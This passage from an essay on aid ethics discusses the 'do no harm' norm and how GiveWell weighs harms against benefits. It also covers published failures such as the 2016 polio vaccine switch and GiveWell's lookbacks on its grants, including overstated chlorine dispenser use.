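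But most of the help went to the Garmi. A single worker earned about 80% of a family's food, and anyone who wanted to work could do so. A Garmi family with two workers could therefore earn 160% of what it needed while Kulyabi families nearby were short of food. The manual suggests several changes. The risks in the last column are illustrative:

| Original choice | Possible harm | Alternative | Risk of the alternative |
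| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild private houses | Most of the benefit goes to Garmi families | Repair schools, clinics and irrigation that both groups use | Families stay homeless for longer |
| Work in the worst-hit villages | The two groups rarely work together | Start in mixed villages | The people in greatest need wait |
| Pay in food | Some families have a surplus while others go short | Pay in cash, so that more people benefit from the spending | Food prices rise for people without work |
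| Set priorities from a damage survey | The project bypasses the elders' committees | Let the committees or mosques decide | Elders favor their own relatives |

The manual presents the added tension as a likely effect of the program but gives no measurements to show that it happened. Garmi families might have shared or traded their extra food with Kulyabi neighbors, which could have improved relations. The framework helps an agency decide what to watch for, but it can't replace a comparison with similar places that had no program.

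"Do no harm" can also conflict with impartiality, the humanitarian principle that aid should go to whoever needs it most. The Garmi had lost the most houses and their villages had the worst malnutrition, so the manual accepts that helping them first was legitimate. Moving some of the aid to the Kulyabi might have reduced resentment, but hungrier people would have received less. Di Giovanni says this tension was part of the debate about "do no harm" from the start.

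Another of the manual's cases shows that the analysis can make a trade-off clear without settling what an agency should do. In 1998, between 800 and 2,000 hungry Dinka people walked into Yambio, a part of southern Sudan where most people were Zande. The local people fed them but didn't want them to settle. Seeds and tools would have let the Dinka feed themselves within a few months, but might also have encouraged them to stay.

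### The norm in official standards

In April 2007, ministers and heads of aid agencies endorsed the OECD's *Principles for Good International Engagement in Fragile States & Situations* (2007). The second principle, "Do no harm", warns that foreign interventions can "inadvertently create societal divisions and worsen corruption and abuse" without careful analysis and safeguards. It also says that after serious corruption or human rights violations, donors should judge how suspending or continuing aid would affect poverty, conflict and reform, and should cut aid in the middle of a budget year only as a last resort.

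The OECD later extended the idea to support for governments. Its report *Do No Harm* used case studies of six countries, including Afghanistan and Rwanda, to examine how donors can weaken the states they are trying to build.

Charities have their own standard, the *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2024) by CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere. Under Commitment 4, people in a crisis should be able to "access support that does not cause harm to people or the environment". The 2014 edition combined protection from harm with a promise to leave people better prepared for the next crisis. The new edition separates the two to give each more emphasis, according to CHS Alliance's *Comparison table CHS 2014 2024* (2024).

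The commitment describes an outcome, but its requirements are about process. Organizations must "identify, prevent, mitigate and address potential and actual negative impacts" on people, and do the same for the environment. They must also protect personal data, prevent sexual exploitation and abuse by their staff, and reduce their own environmental damage. Because the requirements cover "actual" impacts, an organization can cause harm and still meet them if it deals with that harm properly.

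None of this is binding law. Di Giovanni did not find the phrase in any treaty, and almost no source on humanitarian aid treated it as a legal obligation. Adopting the Core Humanitarian Standard is voluntary, but a charity may claim to comply with it only after a recognized verification.

### A strict rule or a duty to look?

If "do no harm" meant that nobody may ever end up worse off, it would rule out nearly all aid, just as it would rule out surgery for doctors. Any food shipment can attract thieves, and any new clinic can hire nurses away from an old one.

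Carnegie Council's *Development Aid* quotes Anderson as calling it a "moral and logical fallacy" to think that withholding aid would do no harm just because giving it can. Wallace complains that some people have used "do no harm" to justify inaction, and that others look only for damage and overlook what a project could improve. He goes further than Anderson's remark by writing that doing nothing when people are in need harms them.

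Calling a refusal to give aid "harm" stretches the word too far, because people whom an agency never reaches are no worse off than if it didn't exist. But Anderson's basic point doesn't depend on how we define harm. Refusing to give aid has consequences, and an agency should compare them with the consequences of giving it.

An agency can follow "do no harm" if the norm means a duty to look for possible damage, choose the least harmful way of meeting the need, and answer for any harm that still occurs. The duty has to include meeting the need, because otherwise the least harmful choice would usually be to run no project. The norm doesn't specify how much harm the benefits can justify, so the agency must decide that itself.

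IREX, an American development organization, has tried to make the phrase more realistic by changing it to "Do No (More) Harm". Editors kept deleting the extra word, so IREX now explains it in a standard footnote.

A duty to look for harm is easier to follow than a ban on causing it, but also easier to follow only on paper, since an agency can hold a workshop, list dividers and connectors, and carry on as before. Di Giovanni mainly objects that documents invoking the norm rarely specify who should answer to whom when harm occurs. He cites Fiona Terry, who led the French section's work in Tanzania before it withdrew. She later argued that talking about the complexity of crises had become a convenient way for aid agencies to deflect responsibility.

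### Do agencies follow it, and does it help?

Available assessments suggest that donors endorsed the norm long before they followed it systematically. Di Giovanni quotes a 2009 study of aid to displaced people in Sudan and Sri Lanka, which described donors' efforts to do no harm as "essentially ad hoc". He also quotes an OECD review that found little evidence that donors systematically assessed the risks. According to the development magazine D+C, a 2011 OECD study concluded that donors were basically ignoring eight of the ten principles for fragile states. The two exceptions concerned discrimination and cooperation with local authorities, so "do no harm" was among the eight.

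These findings are about 15 years old and mostly concern governments, so they may not describe what charities do now. CHS Alliance's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that 171 organizations had gone through verification against the Core Humanitarian Standard by the end of 2024. This suggests that more organizations are having their procedures checked, but the number doesn't show how well they did or whether they harmed fewer people.

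The Dutch aid evaluations give another reason for doubt. Anderson designed the framework to find aid's effects on conflict, but the evaluators recorded only two such effects, perhaps because so few of them looked for any.

Evidence that the framework improves aid work comes mainly from people who promote it. The project collected case studies of how staff used the framework, and GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, summarizes what the successful users had in common. For example, they assumed that dividers and connectors would keep changing. But careful staff may run better projects with or without the framework, and the case studies don't separate its effect from theirs. Wallace himself says that many people make good decisions without formal training in the method. He also quotes a manager who thought the training had advanced their organization's work by three years, though its staff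 had already been making good decisions.

This is thin evidence for such a widely adopted norm. It gives agencies some reason to think the procedure can help good staff notice problems, but it doesn't show how often staff then change the project or how much harm those changes prevent.

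## How should harm be weighed against the good a program does?

Under "do no harm," each agency must decide how much damage the benefits can justify. GiveWell tries to settle this by estimating the value of a charity's good and bad effects, adding them up, and comparing the total with what the same money would do as cash for poor families. Critics have objected both to the values GiveWell gives to harms and to the idea of adding harms and benefits together at all.

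### How GiveWell counts harm

A GiveWell estimate starts with how common a problem is, how much of it the program prevents, and what the program costs. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives a simplified example of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) handing out insecticide-treated nets in Uganda. Malaria kills about 0.6% of young children each year, and the nets work for two years and prevent about 51% of malaria deaths. The campaign therefore saves about six lives for every 1,000 young children it covers (1,000 × 0.006 × 2 × 0.51).

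GiveWell then adds 15% for the lives of older people and 71% for the higher incomes that healthier children will earn as adults. It adds another 38% for "additional program benefits and downsides" and subtracts 33% because other funders might have paid for the nets. After a small deduction for the charity itself, it concludes that the campaign does 18 times as much good as cash.

Most of the harms are part of that 38%. GiveWell models only a few effects in detail. For each other effect, a researcher guesses how much it would change the final result. The researcher then gives the guess up to three points each for how good the evidence is, how easily GiveWell could model the effect, and whether GiveWell counts the same effect for other programs. A guess with four points gets 40% of its full weight, and one with nine points gets 90%.

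Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyzes charities, reproduced the whole list in an essay for a 2022 contest in which GiveWell invited criticism. It has more than 60 entries, and 18 of them are negative. These are some of the negative ones:

| Program | Possible downside | Rough guess | Weight | Amount counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosquito nets | Children build up less immunity to malaria | −10% | 40% | −4% |
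| Preventive malaria drugs | Serious side effects | −1% | 60% | −0.6% |
| Preventive malaria drugs | Malaria becomes resistant to the drugs | −10% | 40% | −4% |
| Deworming pills | Children would have got pills anyway | −35% | 40% | −14% |
| Payments to parents who vaccinate infants | Prices rise | −10% | 50% | −5% |
| Payments to parents who vaccinate infants | The vaccine itself causes polio outbreaks | −5% | 40% | −2% |

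For nets, the extra benefits on the list total about 45% and the downsides 6%, excluding a few entries without a fixed figure. GiveWell's simplified example combines them in a single line, so someone who sees only "38%" can't tell whether GiveWell found hardly any harm, or a lot of harm and even more benefit.

### Bed nets used for fishing

The list has 13 entries for bed nets, but none is for damage to fish stocks, which is probably the best-known complaint about them. In January 2015 The New York Times reported that people in several African countries were using bed nets to fish. The mesh is so fine that it traps young fish, which ordinary fishing nets let through, and the insecticide can kill fish too. In one study, about 90% of households in villages along Lake Tanganyika had fished with bed nets.

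GiveWell's *Putting the problem of bed nets used for fishing in perspective* (2015) argued that most nets end up over beds. Surveyors sent by the Against Malaria Foundation into people's houses find nets hanging in 80 to 90% of the houses six months after a distribution. For other distributions, GiveWell estimated that people use 60 to 80% of the nets, after lowering the survey figures because people overstate their use. In one small study, about 85% of people said they used their nets, but spot visits found that only around 70% did.

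GiveWell's estimates already allow for nets that nobody sleeps under. They therefore account for a child who gets malaria because the family is using its net to fish, but not for a neighbor who can no longer catch enough fish. GiveWell replied that the evidence for this second harm was very limited. The Times had cited falling fish numbers in Zambia and a drop in Madagascar's industrial shrimp catch from 8,652 tons in 2002 to 3,143 in 2010, but either could have had other causes.

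That criticism of the article was fair, but it didn't show that the harm was small, because hardly anyone had tried to measure it.

Two later studies make the harm much more plausible. In 2018 Rebecca Short and colleagues surveyed people with experience of fishing communities and received reports of mosquito-net fishing from across the tropics, especially Africa. In 2019 Benjamin Jones and Richard Unsworth reported that nets in northern Mozambique caught mainly very small fish, and warned that this threatened people's food supply. Neither study established how far the nets had reduced fish stocks or how many people went hungry as a result.

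By a rough calculation, fishing with the nets would cancel out the campaign's benefit only if it killed one person for every 50 nets used that way. A population of about 6,000 includes a thousand young children and would get about 3,000 nets. If a tenth of the nets went to fishing, 300 would be misused, while the campaign would save about six children's lives. A death rate that high seems very unlikely, especially since the people fishing also eat or sell the catch.

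The balance could be quite different on a lakeshore where people use most of the bed nets for fishing. The campaign would save few lives there and do most of its damage. GiveWell accepted in 2015 that hungry waterside communities might need another approach to malaria, but thought these communities were isolated cases.

### When caution favors the program

GiveWell is generally suspicious of good results. For example, in the main trial of deworming, treated children earned about 10% more as adults. GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect because nobody has replicated the finding and it seems implausibly large.

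Joshi objects that GiveWell discounts uncertain harms in the same way as uncertain benefits. This is cautious when applied to benefits, but applying it to harms makes a program look better. Suppose a program does 10 units of good and, by GiveWell's best guess, 3 units of harm, for a net benefit of 7. If GiveWell gives the harm one-third weight because the evidence is weak, the harm counts as 1 and the net benefit rises to 9.

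Weighting harm by the strength of the evidence also penalizes charities that investigate their own harms. Suppose two charities do equal good and each do 3 units of harm. One has paid for a good study of its harm, so GiveWell gives the harm 90% weight and deducts 2.7. The other has never studied its harm, so GiveWell gives it 30% weight and deducts 0.9. The second charity now seems better, and the first would have scored higher if it hadn't paid for the study.

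It can be reasonable to discount some harms. A researcher's first guess may rely heavily on alarming anecdotes, and if such guesses are usually too high, GiveWell should reduce them. But GiveWell also reduces them when an effect is hard to model, which has nothing to do with whether the guess is too high. Some effects are also very unlikely to be positive. Mass deworming might make worms more resistant to the drugs, but it won't make them less resistant. If there is any chance of increased resistance, the expected effect is harmful, so starting from an assumption of no effect is as optimistic as possible.

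GiveWell's response to another contest entrant supports Joshi. Noah Haber wanted GiveWell to rank programs by a pessimistic estimate instead of its best guess. GiveWell declined because it thinks its numbers mostly reflect its considered beliefs already, so a further penalty would move them away from what it believes. If −35% is GiveWell's best guess for deworming pills, cutting it to −14% would also move the estimate away from what GiveWell believes.

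In practice, the difference may be modest. Joshi made his own estimate for the pills, allowing for how many children get them elsewhere, how quickly worms return and how many cheap pills are substandard. He got −11.7%, so GiveWell's −14% was slightly too harsh, though he attributes the close match to luck. When he gave full weight to the downsides of New Incentives, the charity that pays Nigerian parents to vaccinate their infants, its estimated cost-effectiveness fell by 8%.

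Joshi's largest example isn't a harm in the sense used here, because a child who would have got a pill anyway is no worse off for getting it from a charity. The arithmetic is the same, though, and the estimates for the real harms on the list seem to be based on even less evidence. Nine of the 18 downsides have a rough guess of exactly −10%, which suggests that nobody had worked out their size.

### Has GiveWell changed its method?

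GiveWell thanked Joshi for his entry, but doesn't seem to have published a fuller reply. By July 2024 it had replaced the list with a newer version. In late 2023 its staff also looked for flaws in its research on its four top charities, spending two weeks on each. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists 14 issues, and the weighting of negative effects isn't among them.

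The exercise did show that GiveWell had underestimated some downsides. GiveWell had assumed that only about 5% of people would get nets from somewhere else without a campaign, a figure from trials about 30 years old. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), the share of young children who would use such nets is more like 25 to 30%. The correction lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by 20 to 25%. GiveWell also hadn't properly considered what happens to vaccination when New Incentives stops paying parents, so it now lowers its cost-effectiveness estimate for the charity by 10 to 30% in new states.

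One correction went the other way, raising GiveWell's estimate for New Incentives by 8 to 20%, because vaccination rates had been rising more slowly without the charity than GiveWell thought. So a neglected downside doesn't always turn out to be worse than expected. But Joshi's argument would predict the first two cases, since GiveWell had assumed little or no effect in both until someone checked.

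### Leif Wenar's charge

The philosopher Leif Wenar made a much broader attack in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, which WIRED published in March 2024. Effective altruists try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many donate through GiveWell. Wenar suggested asking them "how many people they've killed". He wrote that GiveWell leaves out many well-known harms of aid and advertises only the lives it has saved. He argued that a more honest front page would also show the deaths GiveWell thinks it has caused.

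In one of his examples, bandits killed two people while trying to steal a charity's money. The bandits are to blame for those deaths. But if the victims would have lived had the charity never brought cash to the area, their deaths are still a harmful outcome of the program and belong in the total.

Wenar compared aid to medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects. He objected to people in aid who claim that all they do is improve lives, but he didn't say that aid fails.

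GiveWell replied that its recommendations account for side effects and that most or all of the information in the article was already on its website. It also called parts of the article misleading or inaccurate.

The economist John Quiggin answered in *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024) that the harms are trivial compared with the lives saved. He wrote that if nearly a trillion dollars of aid since the end of colonial rule had raised African life expectancy by just one year, it would have added at least a billion years of life. Gaining the same number through medicine in rich countries would cost at least $50 trillion. This is a good answer to someone who thinks aid is useless, but Wenar had explicitly denied thinking that. Quiggin also suggested at first that fishing with bed nets was far-fetched. He corrected this when a reader sent him evidence that people do it,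 but he still thought it a weak argument against a program that had saved millions of lives.

Richard Chappell, another philosopher, compared Wenar's article to one about people who died after vaccination. Every fact in such an article could be true, and readers would still wrongly conclude that they were safer without the vaccine. Wenar also recommends imagining that your donation might hurt the people dearest to you. In the discussion of Wenar's *Open Letter to Young EAs*, Chappell objected that this test covers only harm from acting, and that a donor who took it seriously should also imagine a loved one dying of malaria because nobody paid for a net.

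Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, also published a reply. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, calls it sensible but thinks it misses Wenar's point about power, which is that outside money changes local people's incentives and who is in charge. A count of lives saved and lost would leave out these changes.

### Omission, display and accountability

Wenar's article combines three complaints that need different evidence: that GiveWell omits harms from its estimates, that it doesn't display them, and that donors don't answer to the people they hurt.

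The complaint about omission is partly right. GiveWell does consider harm, and its list includes drug resistance, side effects and inflation, but it left out damage to fish stocks. In 2025 GiveWell gave itself four out of ten for its progress on factors its models may miss. It has also found evidence that one newer type of net might increase malaria where governments spray houses with certain insecticides.

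In *Effective altruism's blind spot* (2026), Koch and Klop make the most detailed case that such omissions are systematic. They argue that effective altruists have become good at measuring benefits that spread beyond a program's participants, but haven't put the same effort into measuring harms that do. For example, well-funded health campaigns can hire doctors and nurses away from public clinics, and GiveWell doesn't routinely count this. They also cite a Nigerian study in which places with more HIV aid had lower rates of routine vaccination. For cash transfers, GiveWell subtracts 2% for the psychological effect on neighbors, which they think is too little.

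Koch and Klop sometimes overstate the harm. They write that the Philippine cash program raised egg prices by 25% and made rice more expensive, but Filmer and colleagues reported a much smaller rise for eggs and none for rice. The Nigerian result is also only a correlation, and it concerns HIV aid rather than nets. Koch and Klop show that GiveWell has left things out, but they don't show that counting them would reverse any of its recommendations. They want GiveWell to measure effects on non-recipients routinely, make more use of interviews and complaints from local people, and include cautious estimates of harms that are plausible but hard to quantify.

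The complaint about display is correct about GiveWell's front page, but it's less clear that GiveWell should change it. Most readers would take a figure for "deaths caused" to mean that nets or pills had poisoned people. The figure would also be hard to produce, because the percentage adjustments mix deaths with lost income and other effects. It would be more practical to split the 38% in the Uganda example into one line for extra benefits and another for harms. Donors could then see the gross harm without getting the impression that the program is dangerous.

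The complaint about accountability is the strongest, and the replies from Quiggin and Chappell barely address it. Even if a program did far more good than harm, and GiveWell counted every harm perfectly and displayed it on its front page, a Filipino mother whose child was stunted because her neighbors received cash would still have had no say in it.

Wenar's remedy is for donors to shift power to the people they affect and be accountable to them. But the children who would die without bed nets have no say either, and usually nobody can identify them, even afterwards. If donors answered only to people who could show they had been hurt, they would tend to cancel programs that save many more people than they hurt.

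### Can benefits to some people make up for harm to others?

In GiveWell's arithmetic, a benefit to one person can cancel out a harm to another. Wenar questioned this assumption in an earlier essay, "Poverty Is No Pond". The philosopher Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that failing to give to effective aid is like letting a child drown in a shallow pond to keep your clothes clean. Wenar thought giving to aid was more like paying strangers to try to rescue children from a lake. To reach the children, the strangers have to push through a crowded party on a pier with no railings, and they may knock someone into the water.

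*Risky Giving*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, defends Singer with the example of a parent who drives six hours to Disneyland with her two children. Her nine-year-old will enjoy the trip, but her baby is too young to enjoy it and could die in a crash. Most people think she may go anyway. If she may impose that risk for a weekend of fun, a donor can surely impose a similarly small risk of economic harm to give 100 children deworming pills.

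The example is less convincing for a large fund. If GiveWell directs more than $300 million in a year, someone will almost certainly be worse off, so it can't say that it is only imposing a small risk. *Risky Giving* raises a puzzle about a limit on how much risk a donor may impose, whatever the benefits. Such a limit would allow four donations a year that each saved 1,000 lives at a quarter of the limit, but forbid a single donation that saved 4,000 lives at the same total risk, even though the results would be identical. One solution is to drop the limit. Another is to apply it to everything a donor does, or even to what all donors do together, in which case small donors can't ignore it either.

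Who gets the benefits also matters. A child who takes preventive malaria drugs may have a bad reaction, but the same child is much less likely to get malaria, and the parents can decide whether the protection is worth the risk. The Filipino neighbors could not benefit, because the program excluded them. India's forced sterilizations are even harder to justify by their benefits, because the program achieved them by harming people.

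Sometimes a program can avoid the problem by helping the people it would otherwise hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cash program prevents stunting in ten children per village and causes it in four. If its budget covers 100 villages, it prevents 1,000 cases and causes 400, for a net gain of 600. If paying the neighbors as well prevents all the harm but adds 20% to the cost, the same budget covers 83 villages. The program then prevents 830 cases and causes none, so its net gain is larger and it harms no one.

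If paying the neighbors doubles the cost, the program can reach only 50 villages, preventing 500 cases and causing none. Someone who weighs harms and benefits equally will prefer the original version, with its net gain of 600. Someone who thinks it is worse to stunt a child than to fail to prevent stunting may prefer the version with payments. The two versions are equally good if causing a case is 1.25 times as bad as failing to prevent one (1,000 − 400 × 1.25 = 500). Most people who see any moral difference between causing a case and failing to prevent one would probably set the ratio higher than 1.25.

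No evaluation can supply this number, and a funder can apply one only if it records gross harm separately.

### One bad grant in a hundred

Adding up a whole portfolio of grants raises the same problem on a larger scale, particularly for a funder that practices hits-based giving. Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants of $1 million each and later puts a dollar value on the good and the damage each one did. The numbers are again invented:

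| Number of grants | Result of each | True total | Total with damage recorded as zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 8 | $5m of good | $40m | $40m |
| 1 | $200m of good | $200m | $200m |
| 1 | $150m of damage | −$150m | $0 |
| **All 100** | | **$90m** | **$240m** |

The foundation spent $100 million and did $90 million of net good, so it would have done more good by giving the money away as cash, assuming a dollar of cash does a dollar of good. If it groups the harmful grant with the 90 grants that achieved nothing, it will think it did $240 million of good and will probably make more grants of the same kind.

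Venture capitalists invest in much the same way, but an investor who puts $1 million into a company can't lose more than $1 million. With these results, a venture fund would get back $240 million, a good return. The company in the bottom row may have hurt people too, but the investor doesn't have to pay for that. A foundation exists to benefit other people, so it has to count what happens to them, and the damage from a $1 million grant can be any size.

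Suppose the foundation thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the grant caused the damage. It should then count $50 million of expected damage, which brings the portfolio's total to $190 million. If it also gave the damage only 40% weight because the evidence was weak, it would count $20 million and get a total of $220 million. But the one-in-three probability already reflects the weak evidence, so this would discount the harm twice.

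Harmful grants are hard to screen out in advance. The best and worst grants may have looked very similar when the foundation made them, since both were ambitious and could have changed a lot. A cautious committee that rejected both would have saved $2 million and avoided the damage, but the $98 million it still spent would have produced only $40 million of good.

Checking a random sample afterwards won't help much either. An auditor who picks ten of the 100 grants will miss the harmful one nine times out of ten. About 81% of the time, the sample will contain neither the harmful grant nor the big success, and the auditor will see mostly grants that did nothing and perhaps one that did some good. An auditor looking for harm has to start with the grants that had the most power to cause it.

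## What have funders published when their own programs went wrong?

Donors can weigh a program's harms only if someone reports them, and the funder often has the best records. In the 2000s, a few American foundations began publishing long accounts of their own disappointing programs, mostly ones that achieved too little. Funders have published far less about programs that left people worse off, and the most serious example comes from a partnership fighting polio.

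### Three expensive disappointments

In 1996 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began a program to improve three poor neighborhoods in the San Francisco Bay Area. It spent about $20 million over ten years, working through community foundations and residents' groups, and then paid Prudence Brown and Leila Fiester to write a candid history. Their *Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change* (2007) credits the program with some useful local organizations but concludes that it did not improve residents' lives as tangibly as Hewlett had hoped. Brown and Fiester also describe strained relations between Hewlett, its partners and the residents.

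The review of Hewlett's program relied mainly on interviews and documents, with no similar neighborhoods for comparison. It could show that life in the three neighborhoods hadn't improved as much as Hewlett wanted, but not whether the program had made anything worse, for example by setting local groups against each other over the money.

The James Irvine Foundation, also in California, spent about $60 million on after-school programs in five cities, hoping to raise children's school results. A review partway through found that the programs were expensive, varied in quality and did too little teaching, and the foundation refocused them on reading. Gary Walker described this in *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative* (2007). Funders probably find it easiest to publish mistakes that they caught and fixed. Walker had also run the research organization that Irvine brought in to help fix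 the programs, so he wasn't a disinterested judge. His account leaves open whether children in the weak early programs would have learned more somewhere else.

Starting in the late 1990s, the Minnesota-based Northwest Area Foundation put about $200 million into reducing poverty, much of it through ten-year partnerships with selected communities. *Gaining Perspective*, the consultancy FSG's later review of the decade, reported that the money hadn't produced the fall in poverty the foundation wanted, and that the foundation's conduct had drawn protests and led it to take compensatory action. Nobody seems to have measured what people lost by counting on the foundation's money, such as volunteers' time or other donors' support.

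Hewlett published bad news again in 2014, when it closed its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative. Since 2006 it had spent about $12 million on organizations that inform donors about charities, including GiveWell. It wanted such information to influence 10% of individual donations in the United States by 2015. Hewlett stopped because research suggested that very few donors compared charities before giving. Critics found this explanation incomplete. The research is a good reason to think the 10% goal was out of reach, but it doesn't show which grants had worked. A few grants could have redirected a lot of money even if the average donor had never heard of the organizations that received them.

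### The polio vaccine switch

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) is a partnership whose core members include the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Gates Foundation. Since 1988 it has helped cut polio cases by more than 99.9%, largely with an oral vaccine that contains live, weakened virus.

The weakened virus in the vaccine can regain its strength. A vaccinated child sheds it for a while, and it dies out if nearly everyone else is immune, but if many children aren't, it can keep spreading and mutating until it paralyzes as large a share of the people it infects as wild polio does. The original vaccine covered all three types of poliovirus, but nobody had detected wild type 2 since 1999, so the vaccine had become the only source of type 2 polio. According to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*, type 2 also caused over 90% of the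 cases in outbreaks that started from the vaccine.

So GPEI decided to remove the type 2 strain. Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the old vaccine with one covering only types 1 and 3. As a precaution, countries were supposed to give each child at least one injection of killed vaccine, which protects against paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from spreading.

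Children born after the switch had little protection against catching and passing on type 2. GPEI therefore had to stop any remaining type 2 outbreaks within two or three years, while most children still had immunity from the old vaccine. Its main tool was a live vaccine against type 2 alone, which could start new outbreaks if too few children received it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of the 26 outbreak strains detected since the switch came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country.

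The first two years looked promising, and GPEI publicized a favorable finding under the headline *Study shows "the switch" was a success*. Then cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. In 2023 GPEI commissioned a formal evaluation, which the CDC paid for. Molodecky and Sutter (2024) concluded in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* that "the switch was a failure."

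In the eight years after the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 virus reached 53 countries and paralyzed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them. GPEI spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. Between January 2010 and April 2016, there had been 318 cases in 15 countries. Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase, but the earlier period was shorter. The annual average rose roughly eightfold, from about 50 cases to about 410.

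Comparing the years before and after the switch doesn't show how many children would have been paralyzed without it. Besides causing outbreaks, the old vaccine paralyzed 200 to 400 of the children who received it each year worldwide. GPEI attributes up to 38% of the cases among recipients to type 2, so the switch may have prevented as many as 150 a year, or 1,200 over eight years. Outbreaks at the old rate would have paralyzed another 400 children. Subtracting both figures from 3,300 leaves about 1,700.

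That is only a rough estimate. Outbreaks might have become more common even without the switch, because countries were running fewer preventive vaccination campaigns. But they would have had to become about five times as common to account for the remaining 1,700 cases. The switch therefore probably backfired. GPEI did not intend the harm, but it had anticipated outbreaks and stockpiled vaccine to fight them.

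Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame GPEI's failure to stop the outbreaks. In the crucial fourth year, 42% of the places where the virus turned up were outside the area covered by the country's recent type 2 campaigns. 44% of the time, the next campaign came more than three months after GPEI's headquarters heard about the virus. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their early outbreaks with large campaigns, which suggests other countries could have too.

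One reason for the delays was fear of doing harm. Warnings about the existing type 2 vaccine led some countries to wait for a new one, still in development, that was less likely to cause outbreaks, and the virus spread while they waited.

The evaluators also faulted GPEI's leaders for failing to recognize how serious the problem was or to correct it. A harsher April draft, *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV)*, called the switch an "unqualified failure" and attributed the leaders' inaction to "inability or unwillingness." The final version dropped "unqualified" and "unwillingness" but kept the main conclusion. Neither evaluator was on GPEI's staff, although Sutter had led polio research at the WHO.

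They would have called the switch a failure even if cases had fallen by 90%, because eradication means no cases at all. The evidence of harm is therefore the case numbers, not their use of the word "failure."

GPEI acknowledged "shortcomings in the implementation of the mitigation measures." It attributed the outbreaks to lower immunity than expected, vaccine shortages and poor campaigns. Its statement didn't mention the finding about its leaders, the number of children paralyzed, or any help for them.

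GPEI did change some of its methods. Since 2021, countries have given children more than 1.2 billion doses of the new type 2 vaccine, and type 2 cases fell by about 60% between 2020 and 2023. GPEI also says the evaluation has shaped its plans for eventually withdrawing the other two types. For that withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter recommend defining success and failure in advance, asking critics to write an alternative plan, checking progress every three months, and considering withdrawing the types region by region instead of everywhere at once.

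### What GiveWell found when it looked back

GiveWell published its first lookbacks in 2025. Two or three years after making a grant, its staff typically put newer data on costs, people reached and disease into their cost-effectiveness model and compare the result with their original estimate. The results so far are mixed:

| Grant | What GiveWell expected | What GiveWell now thinks | Main reason for the change |
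| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Incentives: payments for vaccinating infants in Nigeria, $17 million | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 deaths averted | Cost per child fell from about $40 to $20 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A supplements in Nigeria, $5.5 million over two years | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 deaths averted | Less deficiency, and more children would have got supplements anyway |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers in three African countries, about $65 million | About 5 million users | About 2 million users | The charity's own monitoring overstated use |
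| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | About 25% fewer child deaths | Little change |

The death figures for the first two grants come from GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. Dividing each grant's cost by those figures shows that GiveWell expected to pay about $4,000 per death averted through New Incentives and now thinks it paid about $2,200. For Helen Keller, it expected to pay about $2,500 and now thinks it paid about $12,000.

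GiveWell estimated these deaths rather than counting them. Helen Keller reached almost as many children as planned, about 2.5 million instead of 2.75 million, but GiveWell now thinks those children needed the supplements less than it had assumed. A newer survey led it to lower its estimate of the share of Nigerian children with vitamin A deficiency from 25% to 14%. It had also assumed that only 5% of children would get supplements without the charity's help, and now thinks the figure is about 45%. GiveWell attributes a drop of about 60% in cost-effectiveness mostly to the lower deficiency rate, and a drop of about 40% to the children who would have got supplements anyway. Together these leave about a quarter of the original benefit (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24).

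New Incentives did well mainly because it became much cheaper. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) gives three likely reasons for the lower cost: economies of scale, the charity's efforts to save money, and a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency. The estimate of how many extra children get vaccinated is still based on a trial that ended in 2020, when the program was much smaller.

### The missing chlorine users

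Evidence Action, a charity that runs low-cost health programs, installs chlorine dispensers beside village water points so that people can add a dose to their containers before filling them. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a $65 million grant for dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The charity installed about as many dispensers as planned, and its own monitoring showed about as many users as GiveWell had expected.

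GiveWell had also helped to pay for a separate study of water treatment in Kenya, which happened to include some of the same villages. In March 2024 the researchers and Evidence Action shared an analysis suggesting that only 33% as many people in those villages drank chlorinated water as the charity's monitoring implied. There was good reason to distrust this number, because the two sets of data didn't match closely in time or place and much of the study's data came from the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

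Evidence Action therefore had its own staff survey 69 Kenyan villages in their usual way while independent interviewers tried to reach every household in the same villages. The interviewers' results implied that 40% fewer Kenyans used the dispensers than the charity had believed. GiveWell used this figure for Kenya in its September 2025 *Lookback* on the grant and guessed that the shortfall in Uganda and Malawi was 25%. At that point, GiveWell thought the grant had gone well overall.

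GiveWell had already paid for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. Its *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* reports that about a third as many people used the dispensers as previously estimated, or roughly 2 million instead of 5 million. The alarming figure from the first study was more accurate than either later adjustment.

GiveWell thinks several small errors compounded. Evidence Action's staff measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a color wheel, which depends on the light and on the judgment of someone who may want the program to succeed. They may also have not followed the rules about which households to visit. If four such errors each inflated the number of users by 30%, the total would be almost three times too high (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9).

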